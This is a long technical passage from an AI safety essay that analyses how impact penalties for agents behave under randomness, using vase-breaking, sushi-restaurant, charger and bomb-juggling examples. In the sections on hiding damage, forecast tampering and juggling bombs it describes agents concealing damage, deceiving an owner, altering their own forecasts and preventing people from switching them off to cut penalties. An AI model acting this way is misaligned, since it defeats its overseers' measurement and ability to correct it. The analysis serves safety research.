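Here bᵢ is the state the world would be in at step i under a baseline policy. The formula has no absolute value signs, so if the baseline is 10, reaching 20 earns a bonus of 10 and reaching 0 incurs a penalty of 10, before multiplying by the coefficient. The average is zero whether the designer charges before or after the outcome. The state and action versions therefore disagree only because of the absolute value, or because of the rule that only decreases count.

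The coefficient is the odds of correction at each step, so a 10% chance gives 1/9. It falls towards zero as the chance of correction does, which agrees with the paper's result that an agent expecting no correction should simply maximise R̄. The paper's conclusion that the penalty becomes more severe when correction is further away therefore appears to be a slip.

The argument for a free gamble depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the time of the correction doesn't depend on what the agent has done. In the restaurant, the customer arrives whether or not the swap succeeded. But if a bad outcome could injure the people who would correct the agent, or cut off their contact with it, the model would leave out part of the damage. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it, or wander too far away to reach easily.

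The model also assumes that people judge a policy by its average result. A restaurant owner who would be ruined by a single bad evening would refuse the swap. A defender of the model can reply that the reward function should already account for ruin, which would make the bad outcome worth much less than 0 and the gamble no longer even. This reply works if the designer knows the right reward functions and their probabilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty over reward functions is itself hard to specify, and randomly generated auxiliary goals may give no weight to ruin.

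The model is also much more permissive than AUP, so it can't justify AUP's formula as a whole. In the model, a guaranteed rise from 10 to 20 earns the agent a bonus, whereas AUP charges it 10. Turner and colleagues included that charge because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. The model also lets a gain for one possible objective offset a loss for another, which AUP does not. The 2022 paper states that it does not derive any existing method as a solution to its model.

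Its experiments offer some support for AUP by the model's standard. Turner and colleagues trained an AUP agent and an agent without a penalty in two small gridworlds, then scored both on 1,000 randomly generated objectives, as if each were the correct one and had arrived at step 10. In a task with a crate that could jam in a corner, the AUP agent scored higher on 780 objectives. In one with a person walking back and forth, it scored higher on 493, and its lead had a mean of 1.22 but a median of −0.03. A policy can therefore score higher on average while doing slightly worse on the typical objective.

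They also tried AUP without the absolute value, so that the agent was penalised for gains in attainable utility and rewarded for losses. Their model uses the opposite sign, yet the agent behaved exactly as it did with ordinary AUP. The two gridworlds are evidently too simple to show which form of the penalty is right.

### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues had already used a related idea in 2020. Their future-task method gives the agent a bonus for states from which it could complete other tasks later, where each task is to reach a particular state. All tasks are equally likely. Without a baseline, this gives the agent a reason to interfere, since it can preserve a future task involving a dish of sushi by taking the dish away from a customer. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that starts from the baseline state, and gives credit for a task only when both agents have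 completed it:

V(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

N and N′ are the numbers of steps the real and reference agents need. In the sushi restaurant, an agent without the baseline interfered once per episode, and an agent with it never did. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agents interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

This bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability in a world without chance, but the two can differ in a random world. The rusty key example shows this, again with later arrivals counted in full. The reference agent has a 1/2 chance of getting into the room. If the real agent does nothing for now, its expected credit is the probability that both agents get in, which is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If it tries the key, its credit is 1/2 when the door opens and 0 when the key snaps, which also averages 1/4. Unlike relative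 reachability, the future-task method doesn't penalise the agent for finding out whether it was lucky. Gains don't always offset losses, though, because the agent gets no extra credit for finishing a task before the reference agent does.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method gives no incentive to interfere, but only for deterministic environments. A small example shows why the proof does not extend to random ones. Suppose a customer takes the sushi half the time, and a future task needs the dish. The published algorithm simulates the baseline with its own chance events, independent of those in the agent's world. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the dish survives in both worlds a quarter of the time, so the expected credit is 1/4. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, the dish is certain to survive in the agent's world and survives half the time in the baseline, so the expected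 credit rises to 1/2 and the agent gains by interfering.

The remedy proposed in the paper's appendix is to compare the agent's world with a baseline in which chance events turn out the same way. If the customer was going to take the sushi, the dish is gone from the baseline too, and saving it earns no credit. The expected credit is then 1/2 whether or not the agent interferes. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by reusing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its chance events. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

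## Does charging for what actually happened encourage gambling?

Charging for what actually happened does not encourage gambling if the charge stays proportional to the damage and the agent maximises expected total reward. Gambling becomes attractive when a large accident incurs a smaller charge per unit of damage than a small one. This can happen when the charge is capped or when the episode ends before the agent has incurred the full charge.

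The worry is that a realised charge lets a reckless agent go unpenalised whenever it is lucky. A robot that takes the short route puts all ten vases at risk but incurs no charge on nine trips out of ten, while one that takes the long route incurs a charge every time. David Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989) discusses the same puzzle in criminal law. Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and is put to death, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. They were equally wicked and dangerous, so it is hard to see why luck should make such a difference.

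Part of Lewis's discussion also answers the worry about agents. People who attempt murder don't separately choose whether to succeed, so the law can deter successes only by deterring attempts. Likewise, the robot chooses a route, not an outcome. The short route carries a 10% chance of a penalty of 10β, which, by the equivalence result, reduces the robot's expected total reward by as much as a certain penalty of β.

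Lewis describes punishing by outcome as a disguised lottery, in which the offender faces the same risk he imposed on the victim. He suspects such a lottery is unjust, though he admits he can't explain why. That doubt matters less for an impact penalty, which is meant to influence the agent's choices, not to give it what it deserves.

### Caps, squares and pass marks

Suppose g(k) is the charge for breaking k vases in one crossing, with no charge if none break. The charge is g(1) for the long route and 0.1 × g(10) on average for the short route. If the routes are otherwise equal, the robot gambles on the short route whenever the charge for ten vases is less than ten times the charge for one.

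| Charge for breaking k vases | Long route | Short route, on average | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| k, up to a maximum of 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Short |
| k² | 1 | 10 | Long |
| 1 if any vase breaks | 1 | 0.1 | Short |

With the cap, half of the damage in an accident goes uncharged. If the short route put a thousand vases at risk instead of ten, its average damage would be 100 vases but its average charge would still be 0.5. A cap of 5 on the expected charge would do less harm here, because the charge for the thousand-vase gamble would fall from 100 to 5, which is still enough to make the robot take the long route. But an expected loss of six vases would then carry the same charge as an expected loss of six hundred. Programmers can also introduce a cap unintentionally, because they often clip rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable.

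Squaring the damage has the opposite effect. The robot would give up as much as 9 units of task reward to avoid the short route. However, a squared charge also gives the robot an incentive to spread damage out. If the designer charges each step separately for new damage, the total charge is 4 for breaking two vases at once but 2 for breaking them in separate steps.

A pass mark can force the robot to gamble. Suppose it earns its reward only if no vase breaks. The long route always breaks exactly one vase, and the short route breaks none 90% of the time, so only the short route can earn the reward. Ma and Yu's shop was in a similar position when it had to order another unit to have any chance of reaching its target. If the mark is "at most one broken vase", the long route always passes and the robot takes it. So a strict standard can produce more reckless behaviour than a lenient one when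 the careful option can't meet the strict standard. A pass mark also stops deterring damage after a failure, since a robot that has already broken one vase too many loses no further reward by breaking the rest.

### Measures that stop rising

A deviation measure can act as a cap even if the designer never sets one. The unreachability measure, which Krakovna and colleagues tested alongside relative reachability, is

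d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

where R(s; s′) is the reachability of the baseline state s′ from the present state s. If the agent can't get back to the baseline, R is 0 and the measure reaches its maximum of 1, however many vases the agent has broken. Krakovna and colleagues call this flaw magnitude insensitivity.

With no discount for arriving later and all ten vases intact in the baseline, the agent loses 1 on the long route and 0.1 on the short route, as in the last row of the table. Switching to an expected charge would not help, because the measure counts ten broken vases as a deviation of 1 before the designer takes an average.

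In a standard test case, a robot has already broken one of two vases and should go round the other, which stands in its direct path. With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty is already 1 and stays at 1 if the second vase breaks, so the robot has no reason to go round it. The stepwise inaction baseline solves this case because it includes the surviving vase, so breaking that vase would add a new penalty of 1. It does not help when a single action would break both vases, since the penalty is still 1, the same as for breaking one.

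Krakovna and colleagues' Box experiment shows the problem in practice. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the right, from where the agent could push it back. After pushing it back, though, the agent would be on the other side of the box, so neither path allows an exact return to the starting state, and both incur the maximum penalty. The agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines, even with the best of the eight values of β tried between 0.1 and 300. Penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility gave near-optimal results. Because the environment was deterministic, the experiment demonstrates the saturation but not the gambling that can follow from it.

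An agent can also appear to behave well because its penalty is saturated. In the sushi restaurant, the agent with the unreachability penalty and the starting-state baseline left the dish alone because the penalty had no influence on its choice. The agent could not reach the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at 1.

Relative reachability partly corrects the problem, since the penalty rises with every vase broken, but the robot would still gamble. Ten vases, each intact or broken, have 1,024 possible arrangements. Each break halves the number the robot can still reach, so breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. The first vase adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the tenth about 0.001. Applying the published formula to the ten-vase room, and ignoring the robot's position, gives a penalty of 0.5 for the long route and an average of about 0.1 for the short route.

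Attainable utility can avoid this if the designer chooses suitable auxiliary goals. With ten goals, each giving a reward of 1 if a different vase stays intact, breaking k vases lowers attainable utility by k/10 on average, so both routes have a penalty of 0.1. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest weighting some states more than others in relative reachability, which would change how quickly the measure levels off.

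### Agents that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies a similar limit in the economics of liability, where people and firms may cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as though it were $30,000.

In Shavell's model, an injurer takes care that costs x, which reduces the probability of an accident to p(x). An accident causes a loss L, and the injurer has assets y, which are less than L. The best level of care minimises

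x + p(x) · L

But a risk-neutral injurer who is liable for every accident minimises

x + p(x) · y

The injurer therefore takes too little care, and none at all if y is low enough. The limit on liability also makes risky activities too attractive. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. Shavell (2005) confirms that injurers decide correctly both how much care to take and whether to engage in the activity when their assets cover the possible harm.

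The ten-vase room shows both effects if the cap of 5 replaces y. As we saw, the cap makes the short route too attractive. Now suppose the robot can slow down on that route, which reduces its task reward by 0.6 units and cuts the risk of an accident from 10% to 2%. Average damage falls by 0.8 vases, from 1 to 0.2, so slowing down is worthwhile. With the cap, the average charge falls by only 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, so the robot doesn't slow down.

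Injurers with limited assets may take too much care rather than too little. They can't lose money in court that they have already spent on precautions, so precautions can seem cheap. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that excessive care is possible when precautions make accidents less likely, but not when they only make accidents smaller.

An AI agent can avoid part of a charge if its episode ends early. Suppose the designer uses the starting-state baseline and charges the robot 1 for each broken vase at each of ten steps, beginning with the crossing. The long route breaks one vase, for a total charge of 10. The short route has a one-in-ten chance of breaking all ten vases, for a total charge of 100, so it also averages 10. But if the crash disables the robot and ends the episode after the first charge, the total is only 10 and the short route averages 1.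 The stepwise inaction baseline removes this advantage by charging for each change once.

Some agents can also choose to end the episode. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that, for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works, termination is equivalent to entering a permanent state with zero reward. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes any action that is certain to terminate it immediately. If rewards are never negative, it avoids such actions, provided that some alternative offers a positive total. Ordinary agents may not follow these rules exactly, but a penalty that makes every remaining step a net loss gives them the same incentive to stop, and an agent that knows it can stop after an accident has less reason to prevent one.

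An agent can also escape the charge if the damage happens after the episode ends. A robot could put a vase on a conveyor belt and finish its task before the vase falls. To charge for the damage, the designer has to keep measuring after the episode ends or charge for the forecast damage when the robot acts.

One of Shavell's remedies, compulsory full liability insurance, is much like an expected charge. Before any accident happens, injurers pay a premium equal to the expected loss. He describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of about $100,000. Its owner may be able to afford the premium but not the damages. Similarly, the short route's expected charge of 1 fits under a cap of 5, but its realised charge of 10 doesn't.

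Insurance works well in the model if insurers can observe how much care the injurer takes and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured injurer takes no care. A penalty based on expected change has the same weakness, because it rewards caution only if the forecast reflects what the agent is doing.

### Disasters missing from the training data

An agent that learns from realised penalties can underestimate a rare disaster because it hasn't happened yet. Suppose each trip on a route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking 2,000 vases and otherwise breaks none. The route breaks an average of 2 vases per trip, twice as many as the long route. But there is a 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61% chance that the disaster never occurs in 500 training episodes. In that case, the agent receives no penalty for taking the route and learns to prefer it.

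The average estimate across many training runs would still be correct. In about 30% of runs, exactly one disaster occurs and the estimated average damage is 4 vases per trip, twice the true figure. These overestimates balance the zeros, but an agent trained in a single run gets only one estimate, which is usually zero. It would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the disaster.

An expected charge solves this problem only if the probabilities come from another source, such as an engineer's knowledge of how the shelves might collapse. If the agent estimates them from the same 500 episodes, it will usually estimate the risk as zero too.

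Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how easily ordinary testing misses rare failures. They trained a simulated humanoid for up to 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, after which it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 further episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing between those 36.

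To address this, they trained a second model to predict which starting positions were dangerous, using data from earlier versions of the agent that fell more often. Testing the positions it rated riskiest found a failure in 33 episodes for the median agent, compared with 110,000 under random testing. The method depends on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one, and on control over the starting conditions, which is much easier in a simulation than in a real building.

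Choosing between agents on their realised charges can favour those that gamble, even when the average charges are equal. Suppose a designer tests 20 robots that take the long route and 20 that take the short one. Each makes ten crossings, and someone replaces the broken vases after every crossing. Every long-route robot breaks ten vases. A short-route robot has a 35% chance of breaking none, so at least one of the 20 will almost certainly have a perfect record. If the designer keeps the robot with the lowest total, it will therefore almost always be a short-route robot. This would still be true if an accident broke a hundred vases instead of ten, because the winning robot is one that hasn't had an accident.

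Even an agent that has experienced a disaster may not keep avoiding it. *Trial without Error* (2017) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning agents avoid catastrophic actions only after trying them. It also reports that when one agent had mastered the video game Pong, its probability of trying an action the experimenters classed as catastrophic kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) explains how this can happen in a neural network that keeps learning from new experience. Once the agent avoids a dangerous state, that state gradually disappears from the training data, and the agent can then drift back towards it. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that rare losses remain difficult even for methods designed to concentrate on them, because so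 few samples contain one.

### Hiding the damage

A realised charge depends on someone measuring the outcome, which gives the agent a reason to interfere with the measurement. Suppose the robot can sweep away every trace of broken vases by giving up 2 units of task reward. It won't do so after breaking one vase, because the charge is only 1. After breaking ten, it saves 8 units by hiding them. The short route now loses the robot 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units on average, while the long route still loses it 1. Concealment caps the robot's loss at 2 units, so a robot that can hide large accidents has a reason to risk them.

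The agent may have a reason to deceive people even if it leaves the sensors alone. In another test case for impact penalties, a system paints a car pink, as instructed. The owner would normally notice and post a message about it, which would change many computers and many people's memories. If the penalty counts those changes, the system can reduce it by tricking the owner into not noticing.

With an expected charge, an agent can't reduce what it is charged by hiding the damage afterwards, because it has already incurred the charge. But if the agent supplies the forecast, it can lower the charge by understating the risk. Concealment remains a problem for any method that checks forecasts against results. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* combines a forecast-based penalty with a loss measured on outcomes, and hidden damage would make the measured loss too small.

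### The case for realised charges

The main advantage of a realised charge is that nobody has to estimate the risk. Lewis illustrates this by changing his lottery in steps. At first, an offender who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one. The court therefore has to work out how large the risk was. Lewis next replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, in which the offender dies if the stand-in victim does. Finally, he lets the crime itself serve as the re-enactment, so the offender dies if the real victim died. The offender still faces the same risk as the victim, but the court no longer has to estimate it.

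The court also doesn't have to decide what "risk" means. Lewis distinguishes the objective chance of death, the probability a very well-informed observer would assign, the probability that was reasonable given what the offender knew, and the offender's own estimate. These can differ, so a designer has to choose one to calculate an expected charge, but not to calculate a realised one.

The robot still needs a forecast to choose its route, and a bad one can mislead it under either rule. If its model puts the chance of an accident on the short route at 5% instead of 10%, it will take that route at first even if the designer charges for realised damage. But over a hundred crossings, with the vases replaced each time, its charges should total about 100, not the 50 its model predicted. An agent that learns from its rewards can use the difference to correct its estimate. If the designer calculates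 expected charges from the same faulty model, they will total exactly 50, and the agent can't detect the error from them.

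## Does charging for expected change make agents too cautious or too careless?

Penalizing expected change can make an agent too cautious or too careless, because the penalty is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. An agent gives up useful work unnecessarily if the forecast overstates the chance of a disaster, and takes risks it should avoid if the forecast understates it. Carelessness is the harder problem, because an agent that searches for the lowest penalty tends to find the actions whose risk it has underestimated.

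### Small chances of large damage

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 100,000 units of damage and is otherwise harmless. If the penalty is 1 per unit of expected damage, the action's penalty is 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10. An alternative that always causes 1 unit of damage has a penalty of 1. The agent would therefore give up to 9 units of task reward to choose the alternative, even though the risky action does no harm 9,999 times out of 10,000.

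Choosing the alternative is right if the figures are accurate, even though it may look timid. If 10,000 robots each face the choice once, the risky action causes about 100,000 units of damage in total and the alternative causes 10,000. A designer who still finds the charge too high probably doesn't believe that the disaster is 100,000 times as bad as the small accident, in which case the deviation measure needs changing rather than the probability.

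Charging for expected change is harder to defend when nobody knows the probability of an accident. The two actions would have the same charge if the risk were 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the risk was no higher than that, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without an accident. With only a few thousand trials, the agent's choice depends on a guess about the risk.

Doubt about the probability also tends to push the charge up. Suppose an engineer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, so the charge is about 50, nearly all of it from the pessimistic figure. Averaging is correct if both figures deserve equal weight. But a vague model can assign a small chance of disaster to almost any action, and the agent may then find nothing worth doing.

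Part of the remedy is to charge the agent only for the risk it adds. Suppose the shelves in a warehouse have a 10 in 100,000 chance of collapsing today if the robot does nothing and an 11 in 100,000 chance if it works, and a collapse causes 100,000 units of damage. The charge for working should be 1 unit, the expected damage that working adds. If the charge were 11, the robot would refuse work worth 5. Charging only for added risk also cancels out any vague risk that applies equally to acting and doing nothing. AUP makes this kind of comparison by subtracting the value of a no-op, but a penalty that compares every outcome with the starting state does not.

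Doing nothing can also be more dangerous than acting, as it is for the driver of a moving car. If the robot repairs the warehouse shelves and cuts the risk of collapse from 10 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, expected damage falls by 9. A penalty on the absolute difference would give the robot a penalty of 9 for making the warehouse safer.

### When the forecast is too low

In the ten-vase room, suppose the robot's model puts the chance of an accident on the short route at 1% when the true chance is 10%. The expected charge is 0.1, compared with 1 for the long route, so the robot takes the short route. This error does no extra harm on average, because both routes really break an average of one vase per trip. But the robot would also take the short route if an accident broke fifty vases, because its model would predict an average of half a vase broken per trip, when the true average would be five.

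A forecast can also omit a side effect entirely. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that what an agent observes depends on its sensors and state representation, and that an agent can observe an effect without recognising it as a side effect. A robot whose map contains no vases would assign both routes a penalty of zero.

The evidence suggests that AI agents underestimate how often they will fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three language models from around the turn of 2026 how likely an agent built on the same model was to succeed at each of 100 software tasks. Before the work began, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but its agents succeeded on only 22% of the tasks. If every failure caused 10 units of damage, the expected charge based on those estimates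 would average 0.1 per task, while the actual damage would average 7.8. When the models reviewed finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success against an actual 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%.

The errors were mostly towards overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an agent described its training pipeline as in a strong state when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. These results concern failure at the task, not damage to other things, but there is little reason to think that agents would be better at foreseeing effects their task gives them no reason to consider.

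### The optimiser's curse

Forecasts that are unbiased for each action can still mislead an agent that chooses between actions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that if someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error was in its favour. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

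An agent that looks for the lowest charge has the same problem in reverse. Suppose the robot knows that the long route breaks one vase, while each of 30 shortcuts breaks 1.5 on average. Its estimates for the shortcuts are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimate for any one shortcut has about a 5% chance of falling below 1, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does is 77%. When that happens, the robot takes the shortcut with the lowest estimate, expecting to break less than one vase, and breaks 1.5 on average.

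Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that can think of more plans may do more damage, even if its forecasts are no worse. The curse is weaker when the true differences between the options are large, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, yet predicts at least three-quarters of the best possible result for a choice that yields nothing. The model is accurate on past data, but the optimiser selects choices for which the model is much less accurate.

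Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured a similar bias in agents that learn to keep a safety cost below a limit. When such an agent is over the limit, its learning algorithm favours actions with low estimated costs. This produces a bias because

E[min (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≤ min Q(a)

where the minimum runs over actions a, Q(a) is the true expected future cost of an action, and ε(a) is an error that averages zero. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two standard algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments. Each estimate also feeds into the estimates for earlier states, so the error can build up until dangerous actions with high rewards look safe.

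These agents learn from realised costs, so charging for realised damage would not remove the curse from an agent's planning. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still list biased cost estimates among the reasons agents break their safety limits.

### Correcting for underestimated risk

One remedy is to base the penalty on the upper end of the estimate. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a standard method severely underestimated costs, and addressed this by training several cost estimators and using an upper confidence bound. This bound is typically the average estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation between estimators.

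In the shortcut example, adding two standard deviations (0.6) to every estimate reduces the chance that the robot takes a bad shortcut from 77% to about 0.4%. But if there were one good shortcut, which broke only 0.6 vases on average, its charge would average 1.2 and the robot would refuse it about 75% of the time. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a similar bound and acknowledges that the bound narrows the set of policies open to the agent.

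The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is more cautious still, because it judges each plan by the worst of the world models it finds plausible. The paper proves that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event of a specified kind will not help such an agent earn reward. The agent can still do better than the mentor it learns from by choosing more consistently among familiar options. However, unprecedented events can also be good. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection to inverse reward design, which considers several reward functions the designer might have meant and then follows a risk-averse policy. The agent therefore avoids beneficial new states along with harmful ones.

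They also discuss quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the best-looking fraction of its actions instead of always taking the top one. This should weaken the optimiser's curse, since the agent no longer always chooses the action whose estimate errs most in its favour. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent will still sometimes pick harmful actions.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. Suppose shortcuts break 1.5 vases on average, the true average for each shortcut varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the robot's errors have the same standard deviation. The best estimate is then halfway between the robot's estimate and 1.5. If the robot estimates 0.9 for a shortcut, the adjusted estimate is 1.2, so the robot takes the long route.

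Unlike a fixed safety margin, this adjustment can also reduce over-caution. If an unreliable model estimates the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 but similar actions have almost never caused one, the adjusted penalty falls. But the designer needs a good record of similar actions, which is least likely to exist for the rare disasters that matter most.

### When ignorance lowers the charge

An expected charge can also give an agent a reason not to learn about the consequences of its actions, depending on when the designer averages. For example, the gamble leaves attainable utility at 20 or 0, while doing nothing would leave it at 10.

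| What the agent knows when it acts | Change in expectation | Expected size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Only that both outcomes are equally likely | 0 | 10 |
| Which outcome will occur | 10 | 10 |

An agent that knows the outcome has nothing left to average, so under the change in expectation its charge rises from 0 to 10.

Suppose two robots face the earlier gamble on the faulty charger, which will either double their ten hours of battery power or drain it. The charger is available for one step only, and plugging in earns 4 units of task reward. One robot has a sensor that shows in advance what the charger will do. Let attainable utility equal the number of hours left, and let the penalty be 1 for each unit of change in expected attainable utility. The robot without the sensor expects no net change, so it faces no penalty, plugs in and earns 4. The robot with the sensor faces a penalty of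 10 whatever the sensor shows, so it refuses and earns nothing. It would do better with the sensor covered. If the penalty is instead based on the expected size of the change, both robots face a penalty of 10 and refuse.

The general relation is another use of Jensen's inequality. If V is attainable utility after the action, b is its baseline value and S is what the agent learns beforehand, then

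|E[V] − b| ≤ E[|E[V | S] − b|] ≤ E[|V − b|]

The first term is the change in expectation for an agent that learns nothing. The second is the average of that change for an agent that learns S before taking the same action. The last term is the expected size of the change, and its average is the same whatever the agent learns. This result follows from the published formulas for attainable utility but is not in the papers that propose them.

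Not knowing the outcome lowers the penalty in this way only if the possible outcomes fall on both sides of the baseline. If the charger either drains the battery or does nothing, the penalty without the sensor is 5 under both rules, so the robot without the sensor refuses to plug in. The robot with the sensor plugs in when it is safe and earns 2 on average. For ordinary damage, then, both rules give the agent a reason to check before it acts.

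However, a penalty on gains can discourage an agent from gathering information, whichever way the designer averages. Suppose checking the sensor counts as an action. After checking, the robot could choose to plug in only when the battery will double, which would leave it with 15 hours on average instead of 10. A measure that counts gains as changes would therefore penalise checking by 5, while one that counts only losses would not penalise it.

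Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that can predict the detailed consequences of its actions has a stronger incentive to do nothing, especially in a chaotic environment. They reject limiting the agent's foresight as a solution, because it needs foresight to avoid side effects.

An agent might also tamper with its own forecasts. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the AI calculates the penalty using its own probability module, and Armstrong and Levinstein ask what would happen if it modified that module. They aren't fully convinced by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were committed to it too. They want the designer to define the module abstractly rather than as the output of a particular box, which the AI could alter.

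Penalising the expected size of change doesn't solve this problem. An agent no longer benefits from probabilities that are vague but correct on average, but a robot that lowers its forecast of an accident from 10% to 1% still cuts its penalty by 90%.

### The breakfast that decides an election

The charge also depends on whose forecast the designer uses. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI's choice of breakfast decides an election by leading a capricious voter to choose Alice over Bob. If the AI can't predict how breakfast will affect the vote, it gives Alice the same chance of winning whatever it serves, so the change of winner adds nothing to the charge for expected change. If the AI knows that apricots will lead to a vote for Alice and biscuits to a vote for Bob, its choice changes the probability of Alice winning by 1, the largest possible amount.

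The designers can't predict the voter, so a penalty based on their forecast would be zero even if the AI decided the election on purpose. A penalty based on the AI's own forecast would count this change, so the AI's forecast is the better choice if the designers can rely on it.

Armstrong and Levinstein also argue that minor events could have swung such a close election anyway. This argument is weaker than the one from the voter's unpredictability. A small push has the most effect in a close contest, so an AI that could tip close contests without penalty might gain a great deal of influence. Suppose it cooks for the deciding voters in 200 elections and raises its preferred candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60% in each. Any one result could have gone either way, but its candidates would win about 20 more elections overall.

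Penalising every foreseeable effect can also make an AI too cautious. Suppose that, without the AI, the voter would have eaten apricots and chosen Alice. He would prefer biscuits, but the AI foresees that he would then vote for Bob. To avoid the penalty, it serves him the apricots, although an ordinary cook would have served the biscuits without considering his vote. The case for letting the AI serve what he wants is weaker if only the AI can make the dish, because then no ordinary cook could have had the same effect by accident.

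### Juggling bombs

Forecasting change also requires an assumption about what the agent will do next. One example from discussions of impact measures is an agent that juggles bombs. Nothing explodes as long as the agent is skilled and nobody interrupts it, so the completed plan may change very little. A penalty on realised change would be zero after every successful performance.

Suppose an explosion causes 1,000 units of damage, and the agent drops a bomb once in 100,000 throws. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that something stops the agent while a bomb is in the air.

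| What the forecast assumes after each throw | Expected charge per throw |
|---|---|
| The agent continues without interruption | 0.01 |
| The agent continues unless something stops it | 1.01 |
| The agent does nothing more | 1,000 |

Inaction rollouts rely on the last assumption. They would stop the agent from juggling bombs, but they also penalise harmless actions that need a second step. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but cannot plan its landing in the rollout, and they suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. This would fix the jump problem, but it could reduce the penalty for juggling to 0.01. That figure also depends on the agent's estimate of its own skill, and Kaddour and colleagues found that such estimates can be far too high.

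Using the true chance of interruption gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. The agent can reduce its penalty from 1.01 to 0.01 per throw by making sure that nobody can stop it. This chance is also hard to estimate from normal operation, because people are more likely to switch off an agent when they see it juggling bombs.

The designer could instead fix the chance of interruption at a value the agent can't influence. If that chance were 1 in 100, the charge for each throw would be about 10. For a jump that would cause 5 units of damage without a proper landing, the charge would be only 0.05, plus a little for the risk of landing badly. The agent could then jump freely, but it would still juggle bombs if each throw earned more than about 10 units of reward.

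## How do displacement and path-based measures behave when outcomes are random?

When outcomes are random, a path-based penalty grows in proportion to the number of changes, but a displacement penalty grows much more slowly because some changes reverse others. A displacement penalty gives the agent a reason to repair accidental damage, but also to undo effects that people wanted. A path-based penalty, which counts each change once, gives the agent no reason to do either.

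### A hundred random steps

Suppose a job takes 100 actions, and each one jolts a nearby box one centimetre to the left or right with equal probability. The designer can penalise the box's final distance from its starting point (displacement) or the total distance it moves (path). For either measure, the designer can calculate the change in each possible outcome and then average the results, or average the outcomes first and then calculate the change.

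| | Measure, then average | Average, then measure |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | About 8 cm | 0 |
| Path | 100 cm | 0 |

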